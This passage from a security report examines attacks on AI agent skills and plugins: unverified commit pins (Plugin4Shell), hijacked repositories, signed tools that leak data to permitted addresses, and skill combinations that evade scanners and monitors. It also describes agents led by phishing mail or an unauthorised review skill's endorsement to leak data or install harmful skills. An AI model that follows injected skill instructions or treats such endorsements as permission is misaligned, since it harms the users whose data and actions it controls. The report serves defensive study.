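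AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September, cites earlier research in which 925 skills "were hijacked", affecting 134,000 agents. AIR uses "hijacked" to mean that someone took over the repositories behind skills already in use, which doesn't mean that all 925 delivered malware. It is unclear from AIR's summary whether criminals or its own researchers took control. Both numbers are AIR's own, and "affected" may only mean that an agent had one of the skills installed.

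In August 2026, Red Hat published advice for people who maintain plugins, the packages that bundle skills with tools and settings. It recommends that nobody, not even an administrator, be able to change a repository's published branch alone, and that two people approve changes to sensitive files. An attacker who steals one account then can't reach the users. This resembles TUF's threshold of several signatures, but GitHub, not the user's computer, enforces the rule. Someone who takes over or buys the whole repository can presumably switch the rule off.

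### A pin that four agents didn't verify

A plugin marketplace is a catalogue that lists where an agent can fetch each plugin. An entry can pin the plugin to a commit, which is one exact state of a repository, identified by a 40-character hash. The marketplace reviews that commit, and every user should then get the same files. Pinning is supposed to protect users even from a hostile publisher.

AIR found that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested a plugin's pinned commit but never confirmed that the files they received matched it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could therefore supply different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the pinned version. AIR named the flaw Plugin4Shell. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fix is one line of code that compares what arrived with the pin and stops the installation if they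 differ.

Even if a marketplace is honest and careful, its review would not protect users. AIR points out that marketplaces can't fully fix the problem because the agent interprets the pin. The attacker needs control of the repository, which Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) says could come from a dishonest author, a maintainer's stolen account or a change of owner. The "millions of agents affected" in AIR's headline are agents that ran vulnerable software, not known victims.

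AIR told the four companies in June. The table shows what had happened by 27 September, when Digital Matters checked the companies' public pages.

| Agent | First fixed version | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179 | Released on 16 June; Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR the next day |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | OpenAI's list of changes mentions the new check; AIR confirmed on 12 August that it worked |
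| GitHub Copilot | None found | No public sign of a fix |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google told AIR on 4 August that it was retiring the product and would not repair it |

Google moved consumer users from Gemini CLI to Antigravity CLI in June, but anyone still using Gemini CLI remains exposed to the flaw. GitHub's documentation described pinned Copilot installations as immune to certain later changes in the repository. But until a version of Copilot checks the files, its users have to trust whoever controls each plugin's repository, even if they pin the installation.

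Some plugins have no pin to check. Red Hat wrote in August that Claude Code's marketplace offered no version pins or hashes, and that a user who reinstalled a plugin got whatever was on the main branch. AIR's account shows that marketplaces can pin plugins. The two accounts may describe different plugins, since a marketplace can leave an entry unpinned. The fix in Claude Code does not protect users of unpinned plugins, which publishers can change at any time.

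### What each approval covered

In each of these cases, the approval covered less than users would reasonably have assumed.

| Case | What the approval or pin covered | What it left out | Corresponding check in TUF |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR's test skill | The files in the skill's folder | The outside page that agents followed | The signed list of hashes, if it included the page |
| Copied Paperclip skills | A listing tied to the repository's name, with no fixed text | Every later change to the files | The signed list of hashes, if a reviewer signed it |
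| Hijacked repositories | The repository's address | Who controlled the address | Signatures from enough of the publisher's known keys |
| Plugin4Shell | One exact commit | Confirmation that the files matched the commit | The hash check on every downloaded file before use |

TUF's hash check would have stopped Plugin4Shell but not AIR's test skill. TUF checks only the files that its client downloads, and a page that an agent opens while following a skill isn't one of them. The skill's folder never changed, so a user who had pinned it would still have run AIR's script. Pinning also failed to protect against Moltbook's fetched checklist, for the same reason. An honest author can avoid the problem by putting a copy of the documentation in the folder, where the skill's hash covers it. The copy will go out of date, though, which is a drawback for a tool that changes every few weeks.

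Whether TUF would have stopped the attack through the copied Paperclip skills depends on who signs the files. Publishers usually sign their own, so TUF would have delivered the attacker's setup document as a valid update. If a reviewer at the registry had held the signing key instead, the new document would not have reached users until the reviewer had read and signed it. But a reviewer would then have to read and sign every update to every skill.

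A hijacked repository falls between these cases. If the publisher keeps the signing keys outside the GitHub account, a thief who takes over the account can't sign anything unless the repository signs releases automatically.

### Treating every update as a new skill

In *Agent Skill Security*, Badhe and Tiwari (2026) tested whether software could do this repeated review. They built a test registry from 327 real, harmless skills, covering work such as managing databases and tracking issues. Each new version of a skill was inspected as if the skill had never been approved, and had to pass before it replaced the old one.

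The inspection had two parts. Fixed rules checked where the update came from and restricted which other software it could bring in. The system then measured how much the meaning of the instructions had changed. A language model can turn a text into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. If the old instructions have the vector **u** and the new ones **v**, their similarity is

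(**u** · **v**) / (|**u**| |**v**|),

which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and lower when the texts differ in meaning. The system flagged an update if the similarity fell too far.

Badhe and Tiwari tried five kinds of malicious update, including ones that asked for more permissions, added harmful instructions or came from someone impersonating the publisher. The inspection detected 92.5% of them but also rejected 37% of harmless updates. Without inspection, the system accepted every update, so by definition all the malicious ones got through.

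These results are encouraging but rough. The paper doesn't give the number of updates tested, so the true rates could differ from these by several points or more. The researchers also made the attacks themselves, and a real attacker who knew about the inspection could keep adjusting an update until it passed.

Both kinds of error occur because the similarity score measures how much the text has changed, not whether the change is dangerous. An author who reorganises a skill to make it clearer may change most of the wording, while an attacker may need to change very little. In Red Hat's example, three lines of a thorough 200-line skill steal data, and adding them would change only 1.5% of the file. Badhe and Tiwari found that the attacks they missed were small changes like this, with injected instructions that stayed below the threshold. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these attacks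 but also reject even more honest updates.

Badhe and Tiwari describe comparing an update to a skill with the skill's original instructions. If an honest author improves a skill for years, it may differ so much from its first version that every release sets off an alarm. Comparing each update with the latest approved version would avoid this, but an attacker could then spread a harmful change over several small updates. The experiment didn't cover attacks that develop over a skill's long history.

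The inspection was stricter with updates than with new skills. The researchers used a related system, in which a language model judged the text, to decide which new skills to admit. It rejected 20% of harmless skills and admitted 7.9% of malicious ones. A harmless update would thus have been nearly twice as likely to be rejected as a harmless new skill. Publishers might respond by updating less often, which has its own risks.

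### The cost of asking again

The obvious way to close the gap is to ask the user to approve every change, but someone with 20 skills that each change once a month would get 240 requests a year, nearly all for harmless changes. If that person reviewed only the updates flagged by the system that Badhe and Tiwari tested, they would still get about 89 false alarms a year.

People read approval requests less carefully after they have seen many of them. Red Hat acknowledges that reviewing everything slows work down, that reviewers miss things when they are tired or the change is large, and that people learn to ignore warnings that don't block anything. A request that users approve by habit may be worse than none, because it makes a malicious update look as though someone had checked it.

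Pins avoid these requests by keeping the old version, but they also keep its flaws, because an author can repair a flawed skill only by publishing a new version. A pin has much the same effect on the user's computer as a freeze attack, except that the user chose it.

Digital Matters found that none of the nine release notes for the Claude Code version that fixed Plugin4Shell mentioned the fix. Someone who updated only when the notes announced a security fix would have had no reason to install that version until AIR published its findings three months later. Digital Matters also found no security advisory from any of the four companies and no entry for the flaw in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities that many organisations use to decide what to update.

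Waiting a few days before accepting an update is a common compromise for ordinary software. It would have worked against the two malicious PyPI packages, which defenders found within hours, but not against the copied Paperclip skills, which nobody removed for three weeks. A delay helps only if someone is looking for problems in the meantime, and in July 2026 far fewer people seem to have been checking skills than packages.

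For plugins without pins, Red Hat recommends that publishers mark each release with a fixed tag and point users to it instead of the changing main branch. Users then choose when to move to a new release. This takes little effort and is worth doing, although Red Hat acknowledges that it doesn't fully solve the problem. Fixed tags protect users from surprise changes by an honest publisher, but users still have to decide whether the next release is safe.

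As with first installs, an organisation can make that decision once for all its staff. If it uses 50 skills that each change once a month, and a reviewer spends ten minutes on each change, the work takes about eight hours a month, however many employees use the skills. The reviewer also needs to read the change itself. Red Hat warns that the description of a change, which an AI model may have written, can be convincing without being accurate. New links to outside pages deserve particular suspicion, as do new instructions that tell the agent to access files unrelated to the skill's job, send data elsewhere or not mention a step.

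A curated catalogue protects individuals from bad updates only if the curator reviews updates as well as new skills and the agent verifies that it received the reviewed files. A curator who reviews updates once a month would delay security fixes by about 15 days on average. Urgent fixes therefore need a faster route, but attackers will try to exploit it by making their own updates look urgent.

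## What a signature on a skill or tool proves

A review protects users only if they receive the files that the reviewer read. A signature can show that they did, even when the files have passed through a mirror or someone else's registry. NVIDIA signs the skills it publishes for its own products, such as one for planning delivery routes with its cuOpt software. In its announcement, NVIDIA calls the signing a public experiment.

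### One signature for a whole folder

NVIDIA took the signature format from machine learning, where a trained model often consists of many files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) introduced the format on behalf of the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. The format suits skills because a skill is also a folder of related files.

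Suppose a skill's folder contains the files *f*₁ to *f*ₙ. The publisher's program computes the hash *H* of each file and makes a list,

*L* = {(name₁, *H*(*f*₁)), …, (nameₙ, *H*(*f*ₙ))}.

It then signs the list *L* and puts the list and signature in one extra file. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that this avoids having to keep two separate files. NVIDIA names its file skill.oms.sig and puts it at the top level of the skill's folder.

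To check the skill, a program on the user's computer recalculates the hashes, compares them with the list and verifies the signature. An attacker who changed a word of SKILL.md would also have to change the list, which would make the signature invalid.

The user also needs to know whose signature it is. Publishers can show this in several ways, and NVIDIA uses certificates, which are signed statements that a key belongs to a certain owner. A root certificate is one that the user accepts directly, along with any keys it certifies, and NVIDIA publishes one for its skills.

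The list also shows whether anyone has added files since the publisher signed the folder. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* recommends a strict check that fails if any files were added, but the commands in NVIDIA's announcement include an option to ignore them. The attacker behind the copied Paperclip skills put the harmful instructions in an added setup document. A check that ignored new files would miss a document like that, though it would still catch any edit to SKILL.md that pointed agents to it.

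### From review to installation

NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills* describes the steps before a skill is released. The author writes the skill and a set of test tasks. An automated tool searches the skill for dangerous code and instructions, checks that the catalogue doesn't already have a similar one, and has agents attempt the tasks with and without the skill. The publisher fixes any serious problems or records why it accepts them. It also completes a skill card, which states the owner, licence, purpose and known risks, and then signs the skill's folder.

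A valid signature may therefore cover a skill with known problems that NVIDIA decided to accept. It may also cover unscanned files, because the signature covers everything but the security scan skips folders of evaluation material and artifacts. A publisher can avoid this gap by following NVIDIA's *Release Checklist*, which calls for a scan of the complete folder.

NVIDIA leaves the final check to users, or to the automated systems that build their software. It asks them to download the root certificate, install a separate verification program and run it on the skill's folder. But its instructions for installing skills from its catalogue don't include this step, so someone who follows only those instructions may receive the signature and never check it. Docker's experience with its optional signing service suggests that this will be common.

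Users download the certificate from the same GitHub repository that holds the skills. An attacker who took over the repository could replace both, and the malicious skills would then pass the signature check. The check would fail for someone who had kept an earlier copy of the certificate, but NVIDIA tells users to download the current one. TUF avoids this problem by including the first root file with the updater.

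NVIDIA also advises users to repeat the check after any local change to a skill. This is good advice because some runtimes load edited skills automatically, and a check at installation can't detect later edits.

### The update attacks against a signed skill

NVIDIA's documentation doesn't mention a version counter, an expiry date for signatures, a way to revoke them or a requirement that several people sign. NVIDIA may have some of these protections internally, such as requiring two employees to approve each signature, but users have no documented way to confirm this.

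The table assesses NVIDIA's documented check against the attacks that TUF was designed to resist. It assumes that the user runs the strict version of the check with a genuine certificate.

| Attack | Does the check stop it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary installation | Yes | Substituted files don't match the signed hashes |
| Wrong software | No | The user doesn't tell the command which skill to expect, so another signed NVIDIA skill would pass |
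| Rollback | No | An old folder still matches its old signature |
| Freeze | No | The check gives no sign that a newer version exists |
| Mix-and-match within one skill | Yes | One signature covers all the files |
| Mix-and-match between skills | No | Each skill has its own signature, and no signed list ties their versions together |
| Key compromise | No | A thief can sign any skill, and users have no documented way to reject the stolen key |

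If NVIDIA finds an unsafe instruction in one of its skills and publishes a corrected version, another registry could keep serving the old folder, which would still pass the signature check. A user might compare the version on the skill card with the one in NVIDIA's catalogue. People who install directly from NVIDIA are less likely to get an outdated version because it updates the catalogue daily. The problem mainly affects copies from other sources, which is also where a signature is most useful.

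The root certificate presumably expires, as certificates normally do. That would limit how long users accept the key, but it wouldn't show whether a particular skill was current.

TUF lets a publisher replace stolen keys using offline root keys. NVIDIA's certificates could allow something similar, since the root could certify a new signing key. But users would also have to stop accepting the old key, and the documented command doesn't take a list of revoked keys.

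The format also supports signing through Sigstore, which lets users check that a signature came from a particular account, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows. Sigstore records signatures in a public log, so a publisher that watched the log could spot a signature it hadn't made. This would help the publisher discover a theft sooner, but some users might already have installed a malicious skill.

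The missing protections are understandable in an experiment, because TUF takes work to run. Even without them, users can check the signature to confirm that NVIDIA signed a skill, wherever they got it. They can't confirm this from the name of the account that uploaded it.

### An attacker with everything except the keys

A formal model helps separate the flaws NVIDIA could fix with a better signature from those no signature on a skill could fix. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adapts Dolev and Yao's 1983 model for studying secure communication. In the original model, the attacker controls the whole network but can't break the cryptography. Bhardwaj treats the route from a skill's author to its user as the network, and the skills as messages.

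This attacker can intercept, modify or drop a skill on its way to the user. They can also add skills to a registry, change its existing entries and write skills with any content. But they can't sign anything with a key they don't have.

If users accept only skills signed by a publisher they trust, they will reject any skill an attacker has modified. But the attacker can still send them an old version or withhold every new one. A stronger signature on the skill wouldn't help, because every file the users receive is genuine. They need separate signed information about which version is current, such as TUF's timestamp.

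Bhardwaj proves that this attacker can reproduce the effects of any other attacker in the same kind of model, so a defence that works against this one works against all of them. The proof matches each action of the other attacker to one of the powers above, so it covers only attackers limited to those powers. The model also assumes that skills can't break out of a correctly built sandbox, and it barely covers stolen keys, which were the main concern of TUF's designers.

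Bhardwaj's tool, SkillFortify, doesn't sign skills yet. It records their hashes, and it can count a publisher's signature towards a trust score. For a skill that doesn't depend on any others, the default score is

*T* = 0.3*p* + 0.3*b* + 0.2*c* + 0.2*h*,

where each letter stands for a number from 0 to 1. The publisher's signature and verified identity determine *p*, an automated analysis of the skill determines *b*, its use by other people determines *c*, and its past security record determines *h*. A score of 0.75 or more earns the label "formally verified".

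Adding evidence about who published a skill to evidence about what it does can make a dangerous skill look safe. Suppose a verified organisation signs a new malicious skill. Nobody has used it, so *c* is 0. If the analysis finds nothing and the lack of past incidents counts as a clean record, then *T* = 0.3 + 0.3 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.8, which is enough for the highest label. The analysis could easily find nothing, because it missed 20 of 270 malicious skills in Bhardwaj's own test and doesn't cover prose that misleads a model into harmful actions.

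### Signed but still unverified

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, May 2026) separates these two kinds of evidence. Under its proposal, a skill with a valid signature from an approved signer still counts as unverified until the operator (the person or organisation running the agent), or an automated testing system the operator has authorised, gives it a higher verification level. This has to happen before the agent's session begins.

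The level determines how often the agent must ask before taking an action it can't undo, such as sending an email or making a payment.

| Level | Evidence | When the agent asks |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | A valid signature at most | Before every irreversible action |
| Declared | An approved signer has examined the skill and vouches that it does only what it declares | Before irreversible actions that the skill didn't declare |
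| Tested | The skill has also passed tests with agents that attempt destructive actions | As above |
| Formal | Software has checked a proof that the skill does only what it declares | As above |

Metere describes the last level as an aspiration. The levels are meant to keep approval requests rare enough that people still read them. Suppose a signed skill sends emails to customers. While the skill is unverified, the agent asks for approval before each email. Once an approved signer has examined the skill, the agent can send emails without asking, but it still asks if the skill tells it to make a payment.

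This is a better use of a signature than treating it as proof of safety, though the second level depends heavily on the signer's judgement. A careless examiner could vouch for a malicious skill, and the agent would then ask less often.

Metere's scheme also deals with some of the update attacks. Every skill has a version number, and the runtime rejects an older version if it has already seen a newer one. This stops rollbacks for existing users but not for new ones. The required fields don't include an expiry date, so a freeze attack could go unnoticed. Metere leaves stolen signing keys out of the threat model and lists removing a revoked signer's skills during a session as an open problem.

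The tests for the third level compare *D*, the actual changes to a set of test files, with *S*, the changes logged as approved and carried out. Each change consists of an action and its target. An agent's run passes only if *D* = *S*.

In 27,000 simulated runs, this comparison raised no false alarms and caught every fault Metere had inserted. This result was almost guaranteed, because each of those faults made *D* and *S* differ. The comparison doesn't check the content of a change. If an agent had permission to edit a report and filled it with false figures, *D* would still equal *S*. It also doesn't detect an agent that reads data and secretly sends it elsewhere.

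### A signed tool that leaked through a permitted address

A publisher may sign malicious code deliberately or without knowing it is there. In 2024, for example, official releases of XZ, a widely used compression program, turned out to contain a hidden backdoor. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) studies this danger in tools that agents call through MCP. Such a tool often runs as a single program for the agent's whole session, so it may handle salary records in one call and an invoice in the next.

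The researchers built a signed tool that sent documents to an outside service to extract their text. It did this correctly, but hidden code kept data from earlier calls and added it to a later request. The service was allowed to see invoices but not personnel records, yet it received both, even though the tool never contacted a forbidden address.

The researchers tested two existing defences, signature pinning and MCPGuard-Dynamic. With signature pinning, the agent accepts only releases signed with a key it already knows. MCPGuard-Dynamic, which Meta released in May 2026, uses the core of the Linux operating system to limit the files a tool can read, the programs it can run and the addresses it can contact. The test session had six calls involving personnel, board, finance and public documents. The table shows how many of three trials leaked data, including results for disposable copies,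 the researchers' own defence.

| Behaviour of the signed tool | Signature pinning | MCPGuard-Dynamic | Disposable copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden code | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Sends data to a forbidden address | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Adds data from earlier calls to a permitted request | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Only the last row compares the systems on the same attack, because the other attacks differed somewhat between them. Three trials are few, but the design of MCPGuard-Dynamic explains the result. It controls where a tool can send data but not which data the tool includes in each request. The leak succeeded in all seven of its configurations.

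The same pattern appeared in a larger set of attacks. Aun and colleagues used a language model to generate 91 working versions of a malicious note-reading tool. A list of permitted addresses, the kind of control MCPGuard-Dynamic applies, stopped all 71 that sent data to an attacker's server but none of the 20 that sent data to a permitted address. Scanning the code first wouldn't have helped much either. After the researchers disguised the hidden code in 52 other malicious releases, a scan flagged only one.

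### Copies that receive only permitted data

Aun and colleagues propose running the tool in disposable copies. The agent's platform verifies the signature and starts the tool in a clean process that never receives any user data. For each call, the platform makes one or more copies of that process. Each copy receives only the data that its destination may see, and the platform discards the copy after the call.

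The owner of the system first attaches labels to the data and decides which labels each destination may receive. Let *ℓ*(*x*) be the labels on an item *x*, and *c*(*d*) the labels that destination *d* may receive. The platform allows *d* to receive *x* only if

*ℓ*(*x*) ⊆ *c*(*d*),

which means that every label on the item is among those the destination may receive.

Suppose a call involves an invoice labelled "finance" and a salary sheet labelled "hr". The outside service may receive only finance data, while the agent may receive both kinds. The platform therefore makes two copies of the tool:

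- One copy receives the invoice and can send requests to the service. Hidden code in this copy has no salary data to leak.
- The other copy receives both documents and returns its answer to the agent. Hidden code in this copy can read the salary sheet, but the platform never delivers its requests to the service.

Data from earlier calls can't leak this way either, because the platform has already discarded the copies that held it. If a tool needs to keep data between calls, the platform stores it separately, with labels that limit which later copies can receive it.

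Aun and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the requests a destination receives can't depend on the contents of any item it isn't allowed to see. The proof works for any tool, however malicious, because only one copy of the tool can reach the destination, and that copy receives only information that is public or that the destination may see.

The researchers then ran 51 attack cases three times each under several defences.

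| Defence | Runs with a disclosure, out of 153 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Signature pinning | 114 | 74.5% |
| Signature pinning and labels on the tool's replies | 108 | 70.6% |
| The same, with limits on files and addresses | 51 | 33.3% |
| The same, with a new process for every call | 15 | 9.8% |
| One disposable copy that receives all the call's data | 9 | 5.9% |
| Disposable copies that receive only permitted data | 0 | 0% |

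The researchers tested their own limits on files and addresses, which were similar to MCPGuard-Dynamic's, but did not test MCPGuard-Dynamic itself. In six of the 114 leaks under signature pinning, the agent passed on the data without any help from the malicious tool.

The fifth row is the most informative. Discarding the copy after each call removed most of the leaks, but some remained because the tool could still mix data within a single call. Giving each destination its own copy stopped the remaining leaks.

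The team that designed the defence also wrote the attacks behind these results. Finding no leaks in 153 independent runs would still be consistent with a true leak rate of up to about 2%, and these runs weren't independent because each case ran three times. The proof is stronger evidence if its assumptions hold.

The method is fast enough for ordinary use. A call that needed one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds. Four official MCP servers gave their usual results in 780 calls, except for the time shown by a clock tool. But a tool that stores information only in its own memory would lose it after each call, so its developer would have to make it use the platform's storage.

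### The assumptions behind the proof

The proof assumes that the operating system and the platform work correctly. Each copy must be able to communicate only through the platform, and the clean process must never have received user data. The platform must also treat any reply from an outside service as though it contained everything the service may see. Aun and colleagues exclude timing leaks, in which a tool reveals information by when it sends a request.

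Labelling files correctly may be the hardest requirement. A salary sheet mislabelled "public" would get no protection. Someone has to label the files and decide what each service may receive. A company might do this for its personnel records, but few individuals would do it for their home folders.

The names and arguments of calls also count as public. For example, a web search tool usually receives the user's question as an argument, so anything private in the question could reach every service the tool is allowed to contact, unless the platform passes the question as a labelled item.

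Tools that run on someone else's server get weaker protection because the platform can't make copies of them. The platform must assume that each reply may contain anything the server was allowed to read. In one test, this assumption blocked three public posts from a harmless remote tool, compared with one under ordinary labels.

The method doesn't address harmful commands. The platform would deliver a request to delete a customer database if the request contained no secret data and its destination was permitted. The researchers say another system must decide which actions to allow. The method also doesn't address malicious instructions in a SKILL.md file, because the agent itself carries those out with its own data and permissions.

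### Attribution, revocation and intent

Signatures are still useful after an attack because they connect a harmful release to a particular key. Aun and colleagues add a way to gather evidence. When two copies of a tool send different requests to the same destination, the platform records the difference. An investigator can then rerun the signed release to find out whether the difference came from data the destination wasn't allowed to see.

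In the 153 runs, four releases triggered such a record, and reruns confirmed a violation in three of them. The matched test against MCPGuard-Dynamic produced no evidence, because no copy ever held data it could leak. The user would have been safe but might not have learned that the tool was malicious.

A confirmed violation gives users a reason to reject that release, and perhaps everything else signed with the same key. To do so, they need a secure way to learn that a signature has been revoked. Red Hat's customers lacked one after the 2008 break-in.

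Attribution is less useful when new identities are easy to create. The attackers on ClawHub could have signed all their skills with a new key. The signatures would have shown that the skills came from the same source, but not who was behind it. A signature from NVIDIA is more informative because NVIDIA has a reputation to lose and users can hold it responsible.

Even a signature from an honest and careful publisher doesn't show that an instruction suits the user's purpose. For example, a signed delivery-planning skill might include an instruction to cancel any bookings that conflict with the new route. A dispatcher who asked the agent to reorganise tomorrow's deliveries might want that. But if the dispatcher had asked only what a different route would cost, the same instruction could lead the agent to cancel real deliveries, and the signature would be valid in both cases.

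## Skills that are harmless alone and harmful together

Reviewers, scanners and publishers usually deal with one skill at a time, but an agent may use several in a single task. The agent reads the first skill's output, which influences which skill it uses next and how. Some harms appear only when particular skills run together, so reviewing each skill separately can miss them.

### Harm divided among several skills

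Zhu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Stealth Apart, Harm Together*, studied attackers who deliberately create such combinations. In one example, an agent uses three skills to review a patient's prescriptions. The attacker makes a small change to each skill and justifies it with a clinical reason that a careful developer might give. When the agent runs all three, the summary that reaches the doctor is missing a warning about a severe drug interaction.

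In this kind of attack, the attacker alters two or more skills so that each passes a scanner by itself, but they cause harm when an agent uses them together for a realistic request. Undoing any one of the changes removes the harm. The attacker has to control all the altered skills, which may not be hard because people often install a suite of skills from one developer with a single approval.

The researchers had five language-model agents create the attacks. The agents chose real ClawHub skills that people might plausibly use together, altered them, submitted each skill to a scanner and ran the skills together in an isolated environment. When an attack failed, the agents revised it and tried again. Three human experts checked the successful attacks, and the researchers kept the 213 that all three accepted. These attacks use 3.25 skills on average.

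The attacks succeeded in 89.4% of runs across OpenClaw, Claude Code and Codex, each running eight models. They succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.6 (76.5%) and most often against Qwen 3 72B (97.1%). For any one model, the choice of agent changed the rate by less than six percentage points. The average is a poor guide to how often real users would suffer such an attack, because the researchers had kept only attacks that worked. Those attacks did keep working on many different models, though the makers of several have since released newer ones.

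Scanners that examined one skill at a time approved 87% to 94% of the altered skills, compared with 91% to 97% of the originals. The high approval rate for altered skills was partly by design, since each had to pass one of these scanners to enter the collection. More worryingly, scanners that examined each set as a whole did no better, approving 82% to 83% of the altered sets and 83% to 88% of the original ones. Four monitors that watched an agent at work missed 88.5% of the attacks on average.

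In cases with three skills, undoing one change cut the success rate to between 13% and 18%. That rate is higher than the strict definition allows, but it means removing one skill would stop most of these attacks, even if nobody had identified the others.

Zhu and colleagues also tried a scanner that has a model describe each skill's behaviour, work out what the skills would do in sequence, and come up with a request that would make the result unsafe. The share of attacks that went undetected fell by more than 30 percentage points when each change built on the one before. The scanner helped less when the changes were independent.

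### Ordinary skills that combine badly

An attacker may not need to alter any skills. In *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) searched 13,598 skills that ClawHub had marked clean. They found 612 chains in which an agent could pass one skill's output to another and end up doing something dangerous, such as running code or sending out private data.

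In one test, an agent had a skill for reading email and another for sending it. The user asked the agent to check the inbox and handle whatever needed doing. A phishing email then led the agent to send confidential contract amounts to the attacker. When the researchers repeated the test without the sending skill, the agent refused. The attacker in this test knew which skills the user had installed, but a real attacker might have to guess.

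On average, attacks succeeded on 79.2% of the 612 chains, counting a chain as successful if either of two attempts worked. Against GPT-5.5, they succeeded on 96.9% of chains in the agent OpenCode but only 51.1% in OpenClaw. The researchers attribute the difference to OpenClaw's extra controls on skills and network requests. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much more vulnerable in OpenClaw than elsewhere, so those controls can't be the whole explanation.

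Scanning single skills would have helped more than the researchers suggest. A Cisco scanner flagged at least one skill in 522 of the 612 chains and rated every skill safe in only 84. Rejecting every flagged skill would have blocked most of the chains, but probably also excluded many useful skills.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, estimated how common risky pairs are. They listed the capabilities of each skill, such as reading files or sending data over the network, and ten combinations that a cautious user might forbid. If Cap(*X*) is the set of capabilities of skill *X*, then two skills *A* and *B* that each pass alone form a risky pair when some forbidden combination *F* satisfies

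*F* ⊆ Cap(*A*) ∪ Cap(*B*).

For example, one skill may only read files and another only send data, but an agent with both can do both. The 651 skills that passed alone form 211,575 pairs, and the software flagged 22.25% of them. A person then checked 200 of the flags. After weighting, only 18.2% of the flags pointed to a real risk, which suggests that roughly 4% of all pairs are risky. At that rate, 20 of these skills chosen at random would form 190 pairs, about eight of them risky.

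A further experiment makes these pairs look less important. Wang and colleagues gave six models the same dangerous request and varied only the installed skills. The models agreed to it in 17 of 18 runs with no skills, 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair and 11 of 18 with a risky pair. The risky pair didn't make them more likely to agree, though the experiment measured only their replies because they had no tools to run commands. Many agents can also read files and use the network without any skills, so a skill that adds those capabilities may add little danger.

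### When one skill's output passes for permission

Text from one skill can also change what an agent treats as permitted. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du et al., 2026) tested this in simulated environments, with 401 trials for each of five models, by having agents decide whether to install a harmful skill. On average, the models installed it 1.1% of the time, but 83.9% of the time after a harmless-looking review skill had endorsed it, even though the user had given that endorsement no authority. With the endorsement, Claude Opus 4.6 installed the harmful skill 25.2% of the time, and the other four models each did so more than 96% of the time.

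Another test used 118 requests for risky approvals, such as financial or security decisions. Ten models approved 15.7% of them when the context was unrelated, 27.0% when it included relevant background, and 34.0% when a skill had given favourable advice that was explicitly not an authorisation. More than half of the increase came from the background alone, so the result partly reflects how easily context sways a model.

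In a third test, one skill found a target, such as a file or device, and another could act on it. Given both skills and a neutral request, nine models caused harm in an average of 33.6% of runs, from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 91.5% for DeepSeek-V4. With only one skill, the average was below 2%. This gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because a run counted as harmful only if the agent acted on a target that the first skill had found.

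Xie and colleagues argue that a registry can't list the connections between skills in advance, because two skills may be unrelated in one task and connected in another.

### The difference from a mix-and-match attack

Harmful combinations are like mix-and-match attacks: each file is authentic, but the files are harmful as a set. TUF's snapshot stops mix-and-match attacks by listing the current versions of a repository's files, but it would stop few of the attacks in this section.

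| Combination | Result of a snapshot check |
|---|---|
| A current skill with an outdated version of its helper, from the same repository | The client rejects the outdated version |
| Three altered skills that one vendor publishes as a suite | The client accepts them, because they belong together |
| An email reader and an email sender from different repositories | Each passes in its own repository, and no snapshot covers both |

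A snapshot shows that files existed together in one repository, not that anyone judged them safe to use together. A snapshot of the 67,453 skills on ClawHub in May would have covered about 2.3 billion pairs, almost none of them tested. Agents also often have skills from several publishers and registries that share no snapshot.

Once someone had approved a particular set of skills from one repository, snapshots would still prevent an attacker from replacing one of them with an older version. Approving the set is harder, because an organisation with 50 skills has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, too many to review by hand. Wang and colleagues offer a checker that examines a user's whole set at each installation in under a millisecond, but by their figures about four in five of its warnings would be false.

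### Dependencies that skills don't declare

Reviewers could more easily decide which combinations to check if skills listed the other skills and software they need, but they rarely do. *Skills Are Not Islands* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.43 million skills and found that 36.6% directly depended on another skill, a software package or an outside service. Only 1.4% had a header field that could declare such a dependency.

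Dependencies can have dependencies of their own. One web-design skill named three other skills and no packages, but those three brought in 1,754 packages between them. Jia and colleagues also found 194 skills connected to a publicly reported malicious skill. For 26 of them, the connection came only through a dependency, so a reviewer who read just the main skill would have missed it.

### Approving a skill with all its dependencies

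*Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes ClosureBound, a system that ties each approval to a skill's closure, meaning the skill and all its direct and indirect dependencies.

Suppose a user approves version 1.3 of an invoice skill to make one payment to a supplier. The skill relies on version 2.1 of a banking helper. The helper's publisher then releases version 2.2, which changes the recipient of the payment. The invoice skill's files and signature have not changed, so a check of that skill alone would pass.

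ClosureBound first follows the skill's links to other skills, files, packages, tools, models and services. It records each item's exact version and how the items connect, then computes a single hash, *ρ*, from the whole record. The approval contains this hash, the task and its purpose, the permitted recipients and data, an expiry time, and a set *A* of permitted effects, such as one payment of up to $500 to the supplier.

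The system checks the approval when the agent prepares the payment, and again immediately before the payment takes effect. For the second check, it rebuilds the record from the current versions and works out the payment's actual effect, *e*. It allows the payment only if

*ρ*(now) = *ρ*(approved) and *e* ∈ *A* ∩ *A*(now),

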